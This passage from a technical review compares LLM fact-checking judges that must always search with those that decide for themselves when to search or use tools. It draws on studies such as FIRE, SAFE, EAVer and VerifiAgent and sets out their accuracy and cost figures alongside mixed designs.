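| No search, GPT-4o mini | 0.665 | 0.600 | 0.750 | $0.11 | – |

Xie and colleagues report that FIRE reduced model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5. Those figures are for GPT-4o mini and are averages across SAFE and two other fixed procedures, which used the model more heavily than SAFE did. Against SAFE alone, FIRE reduced model costs by a factor of about 3 and search costs by about 15 with GPT-4o mini, and by about 2 and 5 with GPT-4o.

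SAFE and FIRE appear about equally accurate overall, but the three sets of claims are not equally informative. On FELM-WK and BingCheck, GPT-4o did at least as well with no search as with either procedure. A fact-checker can therefore score well on these claims by never searching, so they reveal little about whether FIRE searches at the right times. Searching clearly helped on FacTool-QA, and SAFE did better than FIRE there with both models. With GPT-4o mini, SAFE caught 79% of the 56 false claims and FIRE caught 59%, a difference of about 11 claims. FIRE probably missed some of these because the model was confident in a false claim and skipped the search.

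Faults in the test sets caused 44 of the 135 failures that the team examined by hand. The faulty entries were not claims (one was just the name "Elvis Presley"), were ambiguous or subjective claims, or had wrong labels. Better sorting would have removed many of them.

#### Forcing at least one search

In an earlier test on 631 other claims, Xie and colleagues made a search compulsory within FIRE. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between FIRE and SAFE, because the rest of the system stays the same. With GPT-4o mini, the share of false claims caught rose from 74% to 78%, and the share of true claims accepted fell from 84% to 81%.

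There were 159 false claims and 472 true ones, so the forced search caught about 6 more false claims and wrongly rejected about 14 more true ones. Forcing the search would be worthwhile if passing a false claim were more than about twice as bad as rejecting a true one. Search spending rose from $0.44 to $0.83, an increase of less than a tenth of a cent per claim. Requiring two searches gave worse results than requiring one, on both true and false claims.

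The researchers kept the version without forced searches because it had a higher F1 for true claims and matched the other version on false ones. Given the same results, someone screening medical advice might choose the version with forced searches.

Whether the model wrote out its reasoning also affected how often it searched. On BingCheck, GPT-4o mini judged most claims without searching when it could reason in writing, but searched at least once for most claims when told not to write out its reasoning. Its verdicts were better with written reasoning, so the extra searches did not make up for the lack of it on these claims.

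### Comparisons from 2026

Few studies directly compare compulsory and discretionary checking, and the recent ones mostly test whether a fact-checker should search again, not whether it should search at all. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports on a FIRE-style system that always retrieves some text and can then request a second round. On 63 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark, it requested a second round for about a quarter and was 47.6% accurate overall, compared with 38.1% for a single round. On 55 claims about climate, it was 56.4% accurate, compared with 60.0% for a single round.

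Those differences amount to six claims gained and two lost. The second round also returned eight passages, compared with three in the single round, so the extra text may explain part of the gain. When given the right evidence, the same model reached 87.3% and 70.9%, so the quality of the evidence mattered much more than the decision to search again.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ran a larger comparison with 293 claims and a model of 9 billion parameters. They tested several ways of controlling the search:

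- A single search uses the claim as its query and then stops.
- The gate searches once, then asks the model whether the evidence is enough. If not, it can search up to two more times.
- The ledger writes up to three questions, searches for each and follows up on those still open.
- The tool agent chooses its own searches and decides what to read.

When the text to search was a small collection built from the benchmark's own evidence, one search put all the necessary evidence in front of the judge for 226 of 228 claims. Further searches had almost nothing to add, but the gate still used more than twice as many model calls as the single search and the ledger more than four times as many. The researchers then switched to full collections, which held millions of passages. These are the percentages of correct verdicts, with two runs of the single search:

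| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, first run | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | About 1 |
| Single search, second run | 66.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 | About 1 |
| Gate | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7–10.9 |

The three adaptive procedures differ from the single search by about as much as repeated runs of the single search differ from each other. The tool agent ended up with complete evidence for 43 FEVER claims, compared with 54 for the single search, partly because it left out some passages it had found. Pavlíček and colleagues had used all 293 claims while developing the system, but the agent showed no clear gain on 714 new claims either. A stronger model might make better use of the freedom to choose.

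The best result for selective searching comes from EAVer, a model that Zheng and colleagues trained for this purpose. EAVer groups the related claims in an answer and rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low. It searches for a group unless its confidence is high for every claim in it, and reuses what it finds for the rest of the group. The 8-billion-parameter version made 3.1 searches per answer and scored 73.4 and 74.1 out of 100 on two benchmarks. SAFE scored 63.4 and 62.1. Zheng and colleagues list FIRE at 63.4 and 69.3 with 38 searches, but its results on the first benchmark may be a mistake, because they match SAFE's almost exactly on every measure even though the two systems search very differently.

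EAVer's advantage over SAFE comes from a combination of training, grouping and selective searching. To isolate the effect of selective searching, Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule. Searches per answer on the second benchmark rose from 4.10 to 7.65, and the score fell from 74.1 to 72.2. This suggests that most of the searches the rule prevented were needless. But if the researchers switched off the rule without retraining the model, some of the drop in score could come from the unfamiliar procedure.

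The confidence ratings did not reliably predict errors. On the first benchmark, verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium ones and 80% of low ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague searches and obscure names lead to precise ones. A compulsory search might have corrected some of the wrong verdicts on high-confidence claims.

### Routers that choose the tool

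The system that Peng and colleagues built scores a response by adding a general preference score to the results of separate checks:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

x is the instruction, y is the response, r_RM is the preference score and aᵢ is the result of check i. All weights are 1. A router selects which checks to include based on the instruction. One check compares the facts in the two responses, and the other writes and runs Python code to test requirements such as length.

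To measure the router's errors, the researchers replaced it with a fixed rule that ran the fact check on two benchmarks and the Python check on the third. These are the percentages of pairs judged correctly, first with the router and then with the fixed rule:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.1 → 76.7 | 68.2 → 70.1 | 75.5 → 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4 → 79.5 | 52.9 → 73.1 | 66.9 → 68.5 |

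The fixed rule did better in every comparison. Routing errors lowered GPT-4o mini's scores by 2 to 4 points and those of the much weaker Llama model by up to 20. Llama surprisingly overtook GPT-4o mini on two benchmarks under the fixed rule, so the exact size of its gains should be treated with some caution. The rule also relied on knowing which benchmark each pair came from, which is knowledge a designer has when all the cases are of one kind but not when requests are mixed.

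In these tests, the fact check took its evidence from the model's own memory, which is the default, so it involved no tool call. Connecting it to Google lowered GPT-4o mini's JudgeBench score from 68.2% to 60.7%, and Peng and colleagues suspect that noisy search results were the cause. The Python check did call a tool, and replacing it with a plain model score lowered the IFBench result from 75.5% to 60.4%.

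*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) first checks whether a solution is complete and consistent. It then chooses a tool based on the kind of reasoning: a Python interpreter for math, a search engine for general knowledge, or, for logic, a symbolic solver, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of rules.

Removing the tools lowered accuracy from 85% to 75% on competition math, from 77% to 74% on logic and from 84% to 78% on general knowledge. On math, the tools mainly stopped the system from accepting wrong solutions. With tools, 86% of the solutions it accepted were correct, compared with 75% without them, although it accepted slightly fewer of the correct solutions (92% compared with 98%).

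Han and colleagues did not test the router separately from the tools, and three of the four datasets for which they report tool use would have been poor tests of it. VerifiAgent used Python for 98.6% of its calls on math, and it used only the solver on logic and only the search engine on general knowledge. A fixed rule assigning one tool to each subject would have made nearly the same choices. Only the fourth dataset, which mixes kinds of reasoning, required all three tools.

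### The case for compulsory checks

A compulsory procedure runs every check within its scope, even when the judge is confident but wrong. This probably explains some of the false claims that FIRE missed and SAFE caught. But the designer or a sorting step has to set the scope, and a claim that the sorting step drops is never searched. Running a check also doesn't guarantee that the judge will use the result. In the small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' system gave 56 wrong verdicts on claims for which the judge had all the necessary evidence. The judge's own verdict was wrong in 46 of those cases, and a later rule overturned a correct one in the other 10.

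Checking every answer the same way also makes verdicts easier to compare. If a judge looks up one model's claims but accepts another's without checking, it is more likely to find the first model's mistakes, and the ranking will be unfair. Identical steps don't guarantee equal treatment, however, since an answer loses points under SAFE for containing many opinions. Verdicts can also vary by chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their judge the same 293 requests twice, it changed its verdict on 20.

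With a fixed list of checks, an auditor can see at once if one is missing. When the judge chooses, a missing search could be a sensible decision or an oversight. But even a complete record can end in a wrong verdict, which an auditor who only counted the checks would miss. One claim in the same study was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions, and the judge correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict.

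### The case for letting the judge choose

Letting a judge choose when to check saves money and time. The money saved on a single verdict is small, because SAFE's searches cost about half a cent per claim even at 2024 prices. Time may matter more, because a judge that supplies rewards during training has to keep up with the model being trained. With GPT-4o, SAFE took about 30 seconds per claim and FIRE took about 8.

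Judges that run fewer checks also take in less misleading material. Forced search in FIRE led to more rejections of true claims, and Google search made Peng and colleagues' system worse on JudgeBench. The fault could lie with the search results rather than with compulsory checking, which would fit the large gains from supplying the right evidence, but designers have to work with the search engines that exist.

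The hardest argument to answer with a longer list is that a judge free to choose its checks can make ones nobody foresaw, such as a new test for an unusual bug. People can add such a check to the list once they know about it, but the list will always lag behind new kinds of work. None of these comparisons measures how often a judge with free choice finds a decisive check that a fixed list would have missed. A judge can also waste its freedom by repeating itself. In the small collections, 99 of the tool agent's 193 investigations of Wikipedia claims ended because it repeated something it had already done.

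A judge that chooses badly which checks to run does worse than one that must run them all. In the invented set of 100 claims, this happened once the judge skipped more than 21% of the worthwhile checks. Findeis and colleagues let a GPT-4o judge decide when to use its tools, and the tools did not improve its results. In Wu and colleagues' paired runs, optional use of a tool rarely beat both fixed policies.

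### Mixed designs

You et al. note that a single system can combine checks prescribed in advance, a plan fitted to the case, and changes made as results come in.

The same invented set shows why that might help. Suppose a rule makes checks compulsory for certain kinds of claim. It covers 32 of the 40 hard factual claims, but also picks up 5 easy ones and 5 matters of taste. That makes 42 compulsory checks. The judge decides about the remaining 58 claims, checks half of the 8 hard ones among them and makes no needless calls. The expected number of right verdicts is

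89.6 − (5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.05) − 4 × 0.25 = 88.25

Checking every claim gets 87.5 right with 100 calls, and this mixture needs only 46 calls. If the same judge made every decision about checking and skipped the check on half of the hard claims, it would get 84.6 right. The rule therefore makes up for a judge that chooses poorly, as long as the rule covers most of the claims that need checking.

#### Compulsory checks for listed kinds of claim

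*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that is told to start with a web search, add a search of scholarly papers for claims about research, and prefer running code for claims about calculations. The agent decides the rest itself, within a limit of eight rounds. It can ignore the instructions because they are only in a prompt. The checks would be compulsory only if a program withheld the verdict until the required call appeared in the trace.

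Pavlíček and colleagues tested a rule that a program enforces. If a claim contains a word such as "said", "declared" or "announced" and the judge has reached a firm verdict, a second model call checks whether the evidence shows who made the statement and when. In the small collections, this check blocked 10 verdicts, 7 of which were right.

The word list caused part of the trouble. One blocked verdict concerned a claim that the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county "had been declared" by a certain date. Another concerned the share of revenue that "goes to states" in Nigeria, because the program treated "states" as a verb. Such a rule needs a reliable way to identify the claims it should apply to.

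A different rule in the same system did no harm. It requires the judge to report a conflict if and only if it finds evidence on both sides. The rule overturned 5 verdicts, all wrong, and 3 of the replacements were right. The effect of such rules also varies with the judge. When ten models judged the same evidence, an earlier set of rules without the attribution review gave one model 4 more correct verdicts and another model 15 fewer.

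#### A compulsory first search

The gate in Pavlíček and colleagues' study and the two-round system in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* are also mixed designs, since the first search is compulsory and later ones are optional. The gate made no measurable difference to accuracy, and the two-round system helped on one set of claims but not on the other. Neither study included a version that could skip the first search, so neither shows how much that search contributes. FIRE's forced search does test this, and it led to fewer false claims being accepted but more true claims being rejected.

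#### A reason for each omission

A designer could require the judge to give a written reason whenever it skips a check. None of the fact-checkers compared here has to do this. EAVer comes closest, because it rates its confidence in every claim before deciding whether to search, but a rating of "high" gives an auditor little to examine.

Requiring a judge to give reasons for skipping a check could also lead it to skip more checks. GPT-4o mini searched less when it wrote out its reasoning, and having to justify a skipped check may make a model more likely to conclude that the check was unnecessary. A fair test would run the same judge with and without the requirement and count the skipped checks, using a set of claims that includes some where the judge's confident first impression is known to be wrong.

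#### A second pass for what the judge missed

The ledger does something similar within a single claim. After its first searches, the model marks which of its questions the evidence answers and searches again for the rest. This was not clearly better than a single search, but the model was small and chose the questions itself, so it never searched for any it hadn't thought of.

Rabinovich and colleagues' detector, which searches finished runs for missing lookups, avoids that weakness because a written policy determines what the agent should have looked up. They used it to study the agents and did not send them back to make the missing lookups. For a judge of factual text, a program could compare the list of claims in the answer with the searches in the trace and return any claim without a matching search to the judge. The judge would then have to check the claim or record it as unchecked.
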